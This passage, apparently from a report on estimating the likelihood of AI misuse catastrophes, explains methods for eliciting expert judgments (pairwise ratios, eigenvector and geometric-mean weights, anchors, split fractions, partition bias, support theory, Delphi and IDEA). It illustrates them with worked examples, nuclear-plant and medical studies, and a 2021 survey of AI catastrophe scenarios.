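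The first two answers would have been enough for a scale. Seaver and Stillwell require only that comparisons link every event to the others, directly or indirectly, so n events need n − 1 ratios. From A:B = 4 and B:C = 2, the analyst would infer that A is 8 times as likely as C. However, errors accumulate along the chain. If each ratio is typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, a ratio inferred through four links is typically wrong by a factor of 4. The analyst also can't detect a careless answer from a chain alone.

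The third answer lets the analyst check the expert's *consistency*, which is agreement among one expert's own answers. Here the first two answers imply a ratio of 4 × 2 = 8, but the expert gave 6, so the analyst has to resolve the conflict. Analysts usually start with a table, or matrix, in which each cell holds the likelihood of the row's scenario divided by that of the column's. The matrix is *reciprocal*, meaning that if A is 4 times as likely as B, the cell for B against A holds 1/4.

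| | A | B | C | Product of the row | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 2.88 | 0.70 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The last three columns show the geometric-mean method, which Crawford and Williams set out in 1985. The analyst multiplies the numbers in each row, takes the cube root (the nth root for n scenarios) and divides each result by their total so that the weights add up to 1. These weights imply ratios of about 3.6 for A to B, 1.8 for B to C and 6.6 for A to C, which are consistent because 3.6 × 1.8 is about 6.6. The conflicting values of 8 and 6 differed by a factor of 1.33, and the method spreads this difference evenly by changing each of the three answers by a factor of 1.1.

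The geometric means are a good compromise because they are the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the expert's ratios and those of the fitted ratios. Using logarithms suits ratio judgments because their errors naturally multiply, as when a ratio is double or half what it should be.

The mathematician Thomas Saaty had proposed a different calculation in the 1970s, as part of a decision method called the *analytic hierarchy process*. If an expert's answers are perfectly consistent, multiplying the matrix M by the column of weights w returns the same weights, each n times as large:

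M w = n w

When the answers conflict, no weights satisfy this exactly. Saaty therefore looks for weights that are all scaled by some other number, λ, when multiplied by M, and takes the solution with the largest λ. This solution, w, is the principal *eigenvector* of M. A's row gives 1 × 0.701 + 4 × 0.193 + 6 × 0.106 = 2.109, which is 3.009 times A's weight of 0.701. The rows for B and C give the same multiple.

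With three scenarios, the eigenvector and the geometric means always give the same result. With four or more they can differ, though not by much if the answers are nearly consistent. Saaty defended the eigenvector because it accounts for indirect comparisons, such as A with B by way of C and D. One objection is that the eigenvector ranking can change if the interviewer asks "how many times less likely?" instead of "how many times more likely?", even when the expert's answers are exact reciprocals. The geometric means are the safer choice for likelihoods because they give the same ranking either way.

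A better-known objection to Saaty's process is that adding or removing an option can reverse the order of the others. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published a standard example in 1983, in which the new option was a copy of an existing one. The same reversal can happen when an analyst scores misuse scenarios separately for likelihood and harm and adds the scores. Suppose A is ten times as likely as B, and B does eight times as much harm as A. A has 0.91 of the total likelihood and 0.11 of the total harm, so it scores 1.02 and B scores 0.98. If the analyst now lists A twice, perhaps as attacks on two equally exposed kinds of infrastructure, each copy of A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.85, so B moves into first place because of how the analyst wrote the list.

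Saaty's defenders replied that a copy can be relevant information, for instance when a buyer values rarity. That defence doesn't apply here, because the expected harm of A does not depend on how many similar scenarios are on the list. It is better to multiply likelihood by harm than to add shares. A then has 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times the expected harm of B, whatever else the list contains.

When likelihood is the only quantity being compared, adding a scenario can reverse the order of two others only if the expert's answers are inconsistent. Suppose an expert says that B is 1.2 times as likely as C. After the analyst adds scenario D, the expert says that B is twice as likely as D and C is four times as likely as D. The row products are 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for B and (1 ÷ 1.2) × 4 = 3.3 for C, so C overtakes B. The reversal reflects the comparisons with D, which imply that C is twice as likely as B. Because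 this conflicts with the expert's direct comparison of B and C, the interviewer should ask about that pair again before trusting either order.

### How much inconsistency is too much?

Saaty used λ to measure the conflict. It equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. His *consistency index* is (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1), which is (3.009 − 3) ÷ 2 = 0.0046 for the expert's three answers. He then divided it by the average index of matrices filled with random answers, which is about 0.58 for three items. The result is the *consistency ratio*:

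0.0046 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.01

Saaty suggested that analysts should ask for the judgments again if the ratio exceeds 0.1, so this expert passes easily.

The limit is loose. If the expert keeps the answers A:B = 4 and B:C = 2, which imply an A:C ratio of 8, any direct answer for A:C from about 2.9 to 22 passes. The direct answer can therefore be off from the implied ratio by a factor of more than 2.7 in either direction. Answers that pass can also be inaccurate, as they are here, because this expert has B and C in the wrong order.

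The random matrices draw their entries from Saaty's own answer scale, and that scale causes a more serious problem for rare events. Experts answer in words, and the analyst records "equal" as 1, "moderate" as 3, "strong" as 5, "very strong" as 7 and "extreme" as 9, with even numbers for answers in between. An expert who thinks A is 1,000 times as likely as B can answer only "extreme", which the analyst records as 9.

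This ceiling can make a consistent expert look inconsistent. Suppose an expert believes that A is 5 times as likely as B and that B is 5 times as likely as C. A must then be 25 times as likely as C, but the highest available answer is 9. If the expert answers 9, the three answers have a consistency ratio of 0.101, which narrowly fails the consistency test.

Saaty replied that the scale is for comparing things of similar size. For a wider range, he advised dividing the items into groups, comparing them within each group, and linking neighbouring groups through an item that belongs to both. This works for likelihoods only if the list contains scenarios spread across the whole range. If it contains only A, B and C, with a thousandfold gap in the middle, no scenario can link the groups.

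A simpler remedy is to drop the words and let experts answer with any positive number, such as 1,000, or with the nearest power of ten. The geometric-mean and eigenvector methods accept both. The threshold of 0.1 then loses its meaning, because random answers between 1/1,000 and 1,000 conflict far more than random answers between 1/9 and 9. The interviewer can instead report the conflict directly ("your other answers imply 8, but you said 6"), which needs no threshold and lets the expert act on it during the interview.

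### From weights to frequencies

The weights of 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11 are only relative likelihoods. To convert them to attacks per year, someone has to estimate the absolute frequency of one scenario, the *anchor scenario*. The frequency of any other scenario is then the anchor's frequency multiplied by that scenario's weight and divided by the anchor's weight. If B is the anchor, with an estimated frequency of 0.001 attacks per year, then A's frequency is 0.001 × 0.70 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.0037 attacks per year.

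| Anchor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.001 a year | 0.0036 | 0.001 | 0.00055 |
| B at 0.01 a year | 0.036 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| A at 0.010 a year | 0.010 | 0.0028 | 0.0015 |

In the second row, the anchor is ten times higher, so all three frequencies rise tenfold and the ratios between them stay the same.

Anchoring on the scenario with the best evidence therefore makes sense. Seaver and Stillwell recommend anchoring on the errors that experts can estimate best and that have the strongest other evidence. Among the misuse scenarios, A seems to fit best, but cybercrime records contain very few attacks that killed 100 people, so experts would have to estimate even A's frequency largely by judgment.

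A second anchor lets the analyst check the ratios. In the running example, the true frequencies of A and B are 0.010 and 0.0010, so A is 10 times as likely as B, but the expert's answers imply that it is only 3.6 times as likely. As a result, the first and third rows of the table differ by a factor of 2.8, even though either true frequency would be a perfect anchor. This discrepancy, which a single anchor would not reveal, shows the analyst that at least one of the ratios or anchors is wrong, and the analyst can then go back to the expert.

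A single number for the anchor also doesn't show how uncertain it is. De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019) use a range instead in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*. They wanted to estimate the risk that a spacecraft explodes during controlled re-entry, and their example was the European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, which carried supplies to the International Space Station. The experts were engineers with little time, so the interview had to be simple.

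Each expert first picks a *cornerstone* event, the one whose probability they are most confident about, and gives a range for that probability. The analyst fits a probability distribution with 95% of its mass inside that range. The expert then says whether each other event is as likely as the cornerstone, or "moderately", "strongly", "very strongly" or "absolutely" more or less likely. Ideally, the expert also compares the other events with each other. The analyst converts these answers into scores, then uses a version of Crawford and Williams's method to convert the scores into weights. The range for each event is the cornerstone's range multiplied by the ratio of the event's weight to the cornerstone's, capped at 1.

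The worked example has four possible causes of an accident. The expert puts the probability of the first cause, the cornerstone, between 0.01 and 0.05. The pairwise comparisons give the four causes weights of 0.162, 0.444, 0.120 and 0.273. The second cause's weight is about 2.74 times the first's, so its probability range is about 0.027 to 0.137. The accident happens if the first or second cause occurs, or if the third and fourth occur together, and its average probability is 0.088. Comparing the causes only with the cornerstone takes three comparisons instead of six and gives 0.097, which is a small difference, at least in this example.

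One advantage of distributions is that the analyst can update them when new observations arrive, even if investigators find out about only some of the causes. But each event's range has the same relative width as the cornerstone's, because the ranges leave out uncertainty about the comparisons themselves. In the example, the upper end is five times the lower end for every cause, including any that the expert knows very little about. For misuse, if a cyberattack were the cornerstone, a biological attack would get the same relative uncertainty as the cyberattack.

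The four distributions are also treated as independent, even though they all come from the same cornerstone. If the cornerstone's range is too low, all the estimates will be too low, so treating them as independent makes the total look more certain than it is.

The verbal scale also limits how far apart two likelihoods can be. De Persis and colleagues chose their scores by considering two events, one with an average probability of 0.5. They meant "absolutely more probable" to raise the other's probability to 0.95. The scores run from 0.17 to 2.55, so if the analyst calculates the weights as in the worked example, no event can come out more than 15 times as likely as another. That range is just wide enough for A and B, whose true ratio is 10, but not for a scenario that is a thousand times rarer. They note that any other pairwise method could replace theirs, so an interviewer could keep the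 cornerstone's range and ask for the ratios as plain numbers.

### A test in nuclear power plants

Advice on estimating the likelihood of rare events has long favoured comparisons. Van Dorp's lecture slides, *Paired comparison methods*, list the Bradley–Terry model and Saaty's process among the alternatives to asking for very small probabilities directly. Seaver and Stillwell ranked methods by the quality of the judgments, placing choices first and ratios ahead of direct estimates. They based that ranking on earlier research and their own experience, and the commission then paid for a test.

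Comer and colleagues recruited 19 certified instructors who trained boiling water reactor operators and had an average of 11 years of experience as instructors or operators. They asked about errors in 35 tasks, 15 involving whole plant systems and 20 involving individual components, controls or displays. Each instructor first compared every possible pair within each set, 295 pairs in all, and marked the more likely error. The instructors then estimated each error's probability directly, on a scale from 1 down to 1 in 10 million. The researchers chose this order because people who had already written down numbers might remember them when comparing pairs. They also shuffled the pairs differently for each instructor.

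The instructors rarely gave circular answers, such as rating A above B, B above C, and C above A. On a scale from 0 (as many circles as possible) to 1 (none), they averaged 0.89 for the system tasks and 0.86 for the others. They also agreed with each other more in their choices than in their direct estimates. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, their choices scored 0.54 and 0.57, while their direct estimates scored 0.39 and 0.42. They also considered their choices more accurate, giving them an average rating of 2.1, compared with 3.1 for direct estimates, on a scale from 1 (accurate) to 6 (inaccurate).

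The probabilities from choices and from direct estimates were similar, with a correlation on a logarithmic scale of 0.94 for the system tasks and 0.89 for the others. This agreement supports the method of calculation, but the true error rates were unknown, and the same 19 people supplied both sets of answers, so any mistaken belief they held would have affected both.

The researchers could compare results for the 20 component tasks with a standard handbook of error probabilities. Direct estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the handbook. For choices, the report gives a correlation of 0.57 in one place and 0.40 in another. Both figures favour direct estimates, though not by much, and the handbook is a weak benchmark because its probabilities generally came from its authors' own judgment or from data on only partly related tasks.

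The test's most useful result for misuse is that the choice of anchors mattered less with four anchors than with two. Comer and colleagues calculated the probabilities for the component tasks several times from the same choices, using anchors from the instructors' direct estimates, from the handbook and from experiments on plant simulators. With two anchors, the probabilities based on the handbook were between 6 and about 60 times as high as those based on the instructors' estimates. With four, they were between 0.6 and 10 times the other figures. The researchers recommend using more than two anchors.

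The choice of anchors changed the ratios between the probabilities as well as their overall level. With four anchors from the direct estimates, the most likely error in the set was about 10,000 times as likely as the least likely one. With four from the simulator experiments, whose probabilities were close together, it was less than 7 times as likely. The experts' choices fit both results equally well, but the first would give a developer reason to concentrate on a few scenarios, and the second would give reason to spread effort across many.

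This is the best argument for asking "how many times?", because a ratio sets the distances without any anchor. But the researchers did not test ratio questions. They tested choices and direct estimates because these were roughly the extremes in the number of experts required and the difficulty of the judgments. In their summary, they call direct estimation preferable for ease and quality, but in their conclusions they report only minor differences and say the decision depends on practical matters such as how many experts are available.

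The instructors had also watched many operators deal with simulated accidents, so unlike experts on misuse, they had some experience of the errors they were judging. Most of the estimated probabilities were above 1 in 10,000. A successful test under these conditions is weak evidence that choices or direct estimates would work for attacks that nobody has seen.

Seaver and Stillwell mention one comparison with real frequencies, from their own unpublished work, in which they used people's choices to estimate the probabilities of various causes of death. The estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the recorded rates, which suggests that the choices contain real information about likelihood. But a correlation stays the same if every estimate is ten times too high or, on a logarithmic scale, if every thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. Someone who needs to know how many times more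 likely A is than B would have to check the estimated ratios directly.

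## How do split-fraction questions work, and how does the list of routes bias the answers?

Pairwise comparison is slow. In the nuclear power test, each instructor made 295 choices to cover 35 tasks. An interviewer can get a number for every route much faster by asking the expert, "Given that a misuse catastrophe occurs, what share comes by each route?" Each answer is a *split fraction*, the share of cases that follows one branch, given that the event before the branch has happened. But the shares depend heavily on which routes the interviewer lists and how finely the list divides them.

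### From reactor accidents to misuse

Split fractions come from *event trees*. An event tree starts with an event such as a burst cooling pipe and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail, so each path through the tree is one way the accident could unfold. A *fault tree* starts from the final failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

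Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, emergency cooling fails in 1% of those cases, and the reactor building leaks in 10% of the cases without cooling. Radioactive material then escapes 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.10 times a year, or once in a million years. As with the steps of an attack, each fraction must account for everything that happened before it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. An analyst who multiplied five independent 1% chances would have expected all five to fail together in one case in 10 billion.

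The same arithmetic works for misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert assumes one of the scenarios in the running example has occurred and gives shares of 70% for cyber, 20% for biological and 10% for chemical. Asked only about the biological cases, the expert says that 60% would involve openly released models, which anyone can download and run, and 40% would involve hosted models, which the developer runs on its own computers. Biological misuse of open models is therefore 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of the total.

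To turn shares into frequencies, the analyst multiplies each one by the total frequency of catastrophes:

| Branch | Share | Attacks a year if the total is 0.015 | Attacks a year if the total is 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 70% | 0.0105 | 0.00105 |
| Biological, open models | 12% | 0.0018 | 0.00018 |
| Biological, hosted models | 8% | 0.0012 | 0.00012 |
| Chemical | 10% | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |

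In the running example, the true frequencies of 0.010, 0.0010 and 0.004 add up to 0.015, so the true shares are 67%, 7% and 27%. This expert is nearly right about cyber, but gives the biological route three times its true share and the chemical route less than half. Because shares must add up to 100%, overestimating one means underestimating at least one other.

### What the condition hides

Like ratios, shares contain no information about the total. Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on every share.

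A route's share can also change because another route has become more or less frequent. If a new safeguard halved the frequency of cyberattacks in the running example, the biological share would rise from 7% to 10% with no change in the frequency of biological attacks. Someone who repeats a survey every year therefore can't tell from a rising share whether a route has become more dangerous.

The threshold of harm matters even more. Suppose every type A attack killed 200 people, every type B (biological) attack killed 10,000, and every type C attack killed 300. Biological attacks would then make up 7% of catastrophes if the threshold were 100 deaths, and all of them if it were 1,000.

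A subtler difficulty is that supposing a catastrophe should change what the expert believes about the world. Leaving out chemical attacks, an expert might be 90% sure that AI adds little to biological attacks. If AI does add little, cyberattacks happen 0.010 times a year and biological attacks 0.001 times, a biological share of 9%. The expert gives the other 10% to the possibility that AI adds a great deal, in which case biological attacks happen 0.040 times a year, cyberattacks are as frequent as before, and the biological share is 80%.

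The correct share is the expected frequency of biological attacks (0.0049 a year) divided by the expected total (0.0149), or 33%. Averaging the two shares with weights of 90% and 10% gives only 16%. This is too low because a catastrophe is more likely if AI adds a great deal, so an expert who learns that one has happened should give that possibility more than 10% weight. An expert who pictures the most likely version of the world and then imagines a catastrophe in it will give too little weight to routes that are dangerous only if some unlikely assumption holds.

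### Shares or ratios?

Comparing every pair of ten routes takes 45 ratios. Giving each route a share of the total takes only nine answers, because the tenth share is whatever remains. A chain of nine ratios, each comparing one route with the next, would be just as short, but the expert would never see all the routes together. Experts can also use shares to divide a total among categories other than routes. In an MIT study, for example, they divided points among levels of severity.

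However, shares alone offer no check on consistency, because any set that adds up to 100% looks equally coherent. The analyst can check consistency by also asking for a few ratios. An expert who gives cyber 70% and biological 20% has implied that cyber is 3.5 times as likely, and the analyst can ask for that ratio directly to see whether the two answers match.

Split-fraction questions also measure small shares imprecisely. If experts answer in whole percentages, a route with a true share of 0.1% gets either 0% or 1%. If they round to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% can stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold range, while an answer of 70% is accurate to within a few percent of its value. The format is therefore least precise for rare routes, and the rare and very harmful ones may be those for which a developer most needs help. Asking in stages helps. An expert who gives 10% to "the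 less common routes", 10% of those to one group and 10% of that group to a single route has expressed a share of 0.1% without using any number below 10%. But each stage adds error, and someone has to choose the groups.

### When a branch disappears

The best-known evidence that answers depend on the list comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). College students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, ending in the branch "All Other Problems", and estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused. One group saw six named branches, and the other two groups saw only three. The instructions said that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Slovic and colleagues reproduce the wording and the results.

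| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
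| Correct share for "other", going by the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

When the researchers removed the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, those causes belonged in the *catch-all*, the branch for everything the list leaves out. Its share should have risen sixfold, but it only about doubled. The students divided most of the missing share among the remaining branches.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. The 13 who saw the full tree gave the catch-all 6.0%, and the 16 who saw the first short tree gave it 21.5%. To match the full-tree answers, the second group should have given it 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics gave the catch-all about half the correct share and the students gave it only 30% of the correct share, though both groups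 of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully for missing branches.

In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower probability to starting failures from *all* causes than people who saw the full tree did. If the same holds for misuse, leaving out a route would lead the expert to give too little of the total to the catch-all, and the total itself might be too low.

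The table also shows that relative likelihoods were more reliable when both branches were named. Students blamed the battery 1.37 times as often as the fuel system when they saw the full tree, and 1.40 times as often when they saw the first short tree. In the second short tree, the ratios between named branches changed more, but never by more than a factor of 1.7. Ratios between the catch-all and a named branch were wrong by factors of about 4 to 6. So an analyst with an incomplete list should trust the ratios among the named routes more than any route's share of the whole.

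In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect the catch-all. People may fail to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust the list because of where it came from. The results suggest that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and show that ambiguous categories can make it worse.

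Misuse is harder on both counts. Nobody has seen most of the ways people could misuse a future AI model, whereas a mechanic has seen most of the reasons cars don't start. Jackson and colleagues note that the nuclear methods assume analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems used in open-ended settings. Routes also overlap more than car parts do. For example, an attack on a chemical plant's computers that releases toxic gas could count as cyber or chemical, so the interviewer has to say where it belongs.

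### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of *support*, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when the only alternative is B, is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

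where s(A) is the support for A. The key assumption is that a broad description usually has less support than its parts have together. "Some other route" brings less to mind than a list of the other routes would.

Suppose an expert's support is 5 for cyber, 3 for biological and 2 for chemical. If the list includes all three, their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Now suppose the list has only "cyber" and "some other route", and the expert gives the second option half the combined support of its parts, 2.5 instead of 5. Cyber's share rises to 5 ÷ 7.5, or 67%, although the expert has learned nothing.

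Asking about each route separately is worse. If the same expert were asked, for each route in turn, how likely it is that the catastrophe came by that route rather than any other, the answers would be 67% for cyber, 46% for biological and 33% for chemical, a total of 146%. Dividing each answer by the total makes the shares add up to 100%, but they still don't match the expert's beliefs. Cyber comes out 1.4 times as likely as biological, although its support is 1.7 times as high.

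Doctors also gave diagnoses more probability when a list named them separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

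In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four possible outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%. The excess vanished when there were only two outcomes, as medical students' averages for dying in hospital and surviving the stay added up to 99%. People seem to underrate alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overrate whatever the interviewer asks about.

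The effect can also change decisions. Medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache and were told that many diagnoses were possible. When the only example given was sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when the examples also included four more serious conditions. A different list of misuse routes might similarly lead a developer's staff to choose different safeguards.

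In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) found that new evidence can push the total of separately judged probabilities further above 100%. Their 115 participants judged how likely it was that a student with a social science major was studying each of four subjects, given one course the student had taken. For all but seven participants, the four probabilities added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students in general, such as statistics, than when it was untypical, such as modern physics. The typical course supported every subject, so the judged probability of each could rise. Similarly, an alarming report about a new model's general abilities could raise experts' estimates for every misuse route if they judge the routes one by one. The shares can't all rise when experts divide a fixed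 100%, which is a good reason to show them all the routes together.

### The pull towards equal shares

Even if experts remember every route, the number of branches can affect their answers. Fox and Clemen call this *partition dependence* in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever events the analyst lists. They suggest that a typical person starts by giving every branch the same probability and then adjusts too little.

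A simple model, similar to the linear one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, makes the size of the problem easy to calculate. If a route takes up k of the n branches on the list, and the expert gives weight q to equal shares, then

stated share = q × k/n + (1 − q) × believed share

Suppose q is one half, and the expert believes the shares are 50% cyber, 30% biological and 20% chemical. With one branch for each route, the stated share for cyber is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.50, or about 42%. If the analyst splits "cyber" into three branches by type of target, cyber has three of the five branches, and its stated shares add up to 0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 55%.

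| Route | Believed share | Stated, one branch each | Stated, cyber divided into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 50% | 42% | 55% |
| Biological | 30% | 32% | 25% |
| Chemical | 20% | 27% | 20% |

The expert believes the ratio of cyber to biological is 1.7, but gives answers with a ratio of 1.3 on the short list and 2.2 on the long one. Partition dependence therefore also distorts the ratios among named routes, whereas removing branches in the car experiment mostly did not change the ratios among the remaining ones.

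The bias inflates the shares of rare routes most. On a list of three, this expert would state 17% for a route whether they believed its share was 1% or 0.1%. The half weight is an assumption, and someone who is sure that a route is nearly impossible would presumably adjust further. Still, any consistent pull towards equal shares sets a minimum below which the stated shares cannot fall.

This model can't explain all of the neglect in the car experiment. Students who saw the full tree gave mischief 5.1%, and an equal share of seven branches is 14.3%. So their average weight on equal shares was at most 5.1 ÷ 14.3, or 36%, even if they all believed that mischief never stopped a car. In the first short tree, the catch-all covered four of the original seven branches but was only one of four branches, so the equal share for those causes fell from 57% to 25%. If the students gave equal shares the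 same weight in both trees, even the maximum weight of 36% would lower the catch-all only from 46.8% to about 35%. The students gave it 14%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause, such as forgetting what was missing. An interviewer has to deal with both problems, and a remedy for one may not help much with the other.

### Repairing the list

Every list needs an explicit catch-all, such as "some other route", because without one the expert has to divide 100% among the named routes. But a catch-all isn't enough by itself, since the car tree had one and its instructions warned people that the named branches were probably incomplete. Interviewers can also ask experts to write down what the catch-all might contain before they give it a share. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend a similar step, spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis, though they know of no simple method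 that eliminates the bias.

They also advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. In the anchoring model, dividing each of the three routes into two leaves cyber with two of six branches, so its stated share stays at 42%. The pull towards equal shares is as strong as before, but the analyst can no longer raise one route's share by dividing it more finely. But "similar" has no exact meaning. There may be a dozen obvious kinds of target for a cyberattack and only three obvious ways to subdivide chemical attacks, and nobody can say whether those two lists are equally detailed.

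In the car experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a tree had only small effects, while showing one branch as two made people think it more important. An interviewer could therefore remind experts of the kinds of cyberattack by listing them under a single heading, and ask for one number for the heading. If the developer needs to know more, a second question can divide that number.

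In the model, asking a second question distorts the answers less than using a longer list. Suppose an expert's true beliefs are 70% cyber, 12% biological with open models, 8% biological with hosted models and 10% chemical, and q is one half. If all four are on one list, the two biological branches get 35% together instead of 20%. If the interviewer first asks about cyber, biological and chemical misuse, then divides the biological cases, the biological total is 27%. The share for biological misuse of open models is 18.5% with the single list and about 15% with two questions, compared with the expert's true belief of 12%.

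Another remedy is to use several partitions and compare the results. In the example with stated shares of 42% and 55%, cyber's equal share rose 27 percentage points, from 1/3 to 3/5, and its stated share rose 13 points. The weight on equal shares must therefore be about one half (13 ÷ 27), which implies a believed share of 50%. Averaging the two answers gives 48%, which is close only because one equal share was below 50% and the other was above it.

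This correction is much less precise with a real panel. Experts who see both lists may remember their first answers, so the analyst would want to show each list to a different half of the panel. Suppose each half has ten experts, and their answers for cyber typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points. The two averages would then typically differ by about 9 points through chance alone, which is not much less than the 13 points the analyst is trying to measure. The analyst can use a small panel to show that an answer is sensitive to the list, but not to correct the answer exactly.

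Asking "of 100 such catastrophes, how many would come by each route?" may help a little, because *Support Theory* reports that the excess over 100% is smaller when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. But the car experiment used that kind of wording, and people still neglected the catch-all.

Pairwise ratios avoid the pull towards equal shares of a list because the expert sees only two scenarios at a time, but the description of each scenario still affects the answer. Support theory implies that "a cyberattack on a hospital, a power grid or a water company" should seem more likely than "a cyberattack on infrastructure" when experts compare each with the same biological attack.

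### An early survey of AI catastrophes

In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used the conditional question to survey 135 AI safety and governance researchers about which AI catastrophes they considered most plausible, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, meaning roughly that humanity had died out or permanently lost most of its potential, and give the probability that each scenario was the one that had happened.

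Three of the six options described powerful AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future, in different ways. The other three were a war that developments in AI had made worse, deliberate misuse of AI, and "other scenarios". The medians for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These medians don't add up to 100%, which is one difficulty in pooling shares.

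Individual answers were much less even. For every named scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

On average, respondents gave each named scenario between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an equal split among six options would give. This could be because strong but differing opinions averaged out, or because many people were unsure and stayed close to an equal split. The wide spread of answers supports the first explanation, and the respondents' low confidence supports the second. To distinguish between them, the researchers would have had to show some respondents a different list.

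The result for "other scenarios" is more informative because people tend to give a catch-all too small a share, yet this one had the highest median. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Anyone who plans safeguards from a published list of threats therefore has reason to keep looking for missing routes before refining the shares of the familiar ones.

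The condition was unclear. The survey counted any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that a safe AI system would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The researchers meant to include such cases, but they agreed that the instructions should have made this clear and that respondents may have understood the question differently. They also acknowledged that the scenarios could overlap.

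The survey's main limit for comparing misuse routes is that it listed misuse as a single option. If the researchers had listed cyber, biological and chemical misuse separately, misuse would have taken up three of eight options instead of one of six. Assuming respondents' answers put half weight on an equal split across the options, that change alone would have raised the total for misuse by about 10 percentage points.

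## How are several experts' comparisons combined?

When experts on a panel disagree, someone has to combine their answers before a developer can use them. The group can talk until it agrees on a number, or each expert can answer alone and an analyst can calculate a combined figure. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls the first approach behavioural and the second mathematical. The procedures below use some of both.

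### Delphi and IDEA

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer a questionnaire in rounds. They first answer on their own, then a facilitator sends everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits the method to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. Early Delphi studies aimed for consensus, but Hanea, Burgman and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers can converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. Because the experts never talk to each other directly, they may also keep misunderstanding the question or each other's reasons.

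The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a conversation and drops the aim of consensus. Each expert first studies the question and gives a private estimate. The facilitator shows everyone's estimates to the group, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ, by email, online or in person. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

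For quantities, IDEA uses the *four-step question* that SaferAI put to its experts. To compare scenarios A and B, the interviewer would ask, in order, for the lowest plausible ratio of A's likelihood to B's, the highest plausible ratio, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the range contains the true ratio. Asking for the extremes first keeps the expert from settling on a best guess too early. Experts also tend to be less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves.

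The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence, often 80%, so that the group can compare them. Suppose an expert's best guess for a ratio is 5, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value lies between 1 and 25. Stretching both sides of the range by 80 ÷ 60 gives a lower limit of −0.33, which is impossible for a ratio. Stretching it on a logarithmic scale avoids this problem and gives about 0.6 to 43, so the analyst should use that scale for ratios.

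### Does discussion make the answers better?

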